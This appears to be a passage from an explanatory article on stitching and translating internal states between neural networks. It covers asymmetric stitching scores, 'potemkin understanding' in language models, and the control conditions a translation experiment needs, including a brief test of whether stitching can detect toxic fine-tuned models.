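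In a more practical experiment, Grant fine-tuned some copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek language model to produce toxic text and others to avoid it. Swaps between two toxic models produced correct token predictions more often than swaps between a toxic and a nontoxic model. Grant suggests comparing new models with known toxic ones to detect misalignment. But two nontoxic models did not match each other significantly better than they matched toxic ones, so a nontoxic model would be a poor reference. All the copies came from the same original model, which makes them much easier to align with each other than separately trained models.

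A two-way swap can succeed even when the map between the networks pairs the wrong concepts. If ten colours in one network and ten digits in another both form clusters that are all the same distance from one another, a rotation or reflection can match the colours to the digits in any order. Training on arbitrary labels could find such a map, and swaps in both directions would then succeed. Counts are harder to match arbitrarily because they have an order, and an experimenter can leave some of them out of the fitting data. Grant also acknowledges that the copied part may include irrelevant activity.

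### Translation that works one way

Ordinary stitching translates from sender to receiver, which may be the wrong direction for testing whether the receiver has the sender's concept. Suppose the sender distinguishes huskies, poodles and cats, while the receiver distinguishes only dogs from cats. A translator from sender to receiver can map both breeds to "dog", and the receiver will work as well as before. A translator in the opposite direction can't recover the breed. If the three animals are equally common, it can do no better than label every dog as the same breed, which gets 67 per cent of the answers right.

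Almudévar and Ortega proved a general version of this. Let $Z_1$ be the sender's state, $Z_2$ the receiver's state and $Y$ the correct answer. If the receiver's last stage makes the best possible use of $Z_2$ and the translator can be any function, perfect stitching from $Z_1$ to $Z_2$ is possible exactly when

$$I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)=0,$$

which means that $Z_2$ contains no information about the answer that $Z_1$ lacks. If $Z_1$ has all the necessary information, some translator can extract it. If it does not, no translator can create what is missing. Nothing in this condition requires the receiver to have everything the sender has.

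They therefore recommend fitting a translator in each direction. Each direction's score is the hybrid's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the receiving network alone, and the final score is the lower of the two. In the example with the two breeds, the final score is 0.67 for naming the breed and 1 for telling dogs from cats.

To test how common this asymmetry is, Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. The scores in the two directions were often close but differed substantially for many pairs. They also compared each pair on CIFAR-100's 100 original classes and on 20 broader groups of those classes. The score for the broader groups was almost always at least as high as the score for the original classes, so two networks may pass a test on a broad concept such as animals but fail one on specific breeds. The comparisons covered only networks of the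 same general type and included no transformers.

Measured similarity also depends on which kind of map is allowed. For every pair, an unrestricted affine map explained at least as much of the variation as a rotation with scaling, which explained at least as much as a rotation alone. So two states can count as equivalent for one translator and different for another.

Success in both directions still doesn't show that two networks use the same concept. When every digit has its own colour, as in the earlier pictures, a network that detects only colour and one that detects only shape count as fully similar by this definition.

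### Correct definitions and wrong uses

A receiver might describe a translated concept correctly and still be unable to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues found this pattern, which they call potemkin understanding, in language models working from ordinary text. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its own words did not rhyme.

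Seven models were tested on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. The next table covers only the cases with a correct definition.

| Task | Example | Wrong answers | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| classifying | deciding whether two words form a slant rhyme | 28% | 24–33% |
| generating | constructing a game in which a given player has a dominant strategy | 40% | 23–62% |
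| editing | completing a haiku with a missing section | 40% | 29–52% |

Guessing would get half the answers wrong in the classification task, so the models did better than chance but much worse than their definitions would suggest. The paper reports a rate of 0.55 for this task because it doubles the error rate, so that guessing scores 1. The models tested include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The best models are now far better than these, so current error rates may be much lower.

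The argument assumes that a person who can define a concept can also apply it, which is doubtful because students can memorise definitions they can't use. Some of the labels also depended on judgement. For the psychology concepts, behavioural scientists had to decide whether posts on an internet forum showed particular biases. Neither doubt affects the main point for translation, that a correct description is only weak evidence that the receiver can use a concept.

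Using the concept in a new task is stronger evidence, and the teachability test in AlphaZero was a step towards this because it required moves in new positions. A test of whether the receiver can combine the concept with a second one has to prevent the sender from supplying the whole answer. If the sender's state for "zebra" already contains "an animal that lives in Africa", a receiver may repeat this without relating zebras to anything it knows. The experimenter can avoid this by recording the sender's state before choosing the second concept, preferably one that only the receiver has learned. The receiver must also answer several different questions about the combination, because it could get a single one right by association.

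### Controls for a translation study

Even the strongest of these tests needs comparisons to show where the right answers came from. Suppose an experiment gives these invented results:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| receiver alone | 20% |
| state translated with a shuffled map | 24% |
| state translated with the real map | 50% |
| receiver's own state for the concept | 60% |
| written message from the sender | 58% |

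Testing the receiver alone measures how well it can answer without information from the sender. This test should use the same question, with an ordinary state in place of the translated one. Otherwise, a hint in the question's wording could be mistaken for information from the sender.

To make a shuffled map, the experimenter randomly reassigns the receiver's states among the paired examples and fits the translator again. This keeps the states and the kind of map the same but breaks the correspondence between the two networks' states. With many pairs, least squares will then map nearly every input to the receiver's average state, which may disturb the network less than the real translation does. The experimenter should therefore rescale the shuffled map's outputs to match the spread of the real translation's outputs.

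Shuffling only within categories gives a stricter comparison. If France can be swapped with Germany but not with a novelist, the shuffled map may still convey that the subject is a country. Any remaining advantage of the real map must come from information about the particular country. Every control also needs the same search over layers and strengths as the real map.

As in the France experiment, the receiver's own state for the concept, inserted in the same place, provides a ceiling. If $T$ is the score with the translated state, $C$ the best control score and $O$ the score with the receiver's own state, the share of the possible effect that the translation achieves is

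$$\frac{T-C}{O-C}.$$

For the results in the table, this is (50 − 24)/(60 − 24), or 72 per cent. The formula becomes unreliable when $O$ is close to $C$, because a small error in either then greatly changes the result.

A receiver that lacks the concept has no state of its own to provide a ceiling, but a copy of the receiver trained on the concept in the ordinary way can provide one. The experimenter should compare the two networks' performance, because training may have changed the copy's latent space so much that its states won't work in the original.

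Text is the obvious alternative to a translated state, and comparing the two helps locate failures. If the receiver can use a concept after reading a description but not after receiving a translated state, the translator or the choice of layer is probably at fault. If neither works, the receiver may lack knowledge that the task requires. In the table, the translated state conveys something, but the receiver is more accurate with the written message. Translation might still be worthwhile if it were faster or conveyed distinctions that the sender could not put into words. To test for such distinctions, the experimenter would give the written message the same computing budget, try several ways of writing it, and look for questions that the receiver answers correctly only with the translated state.
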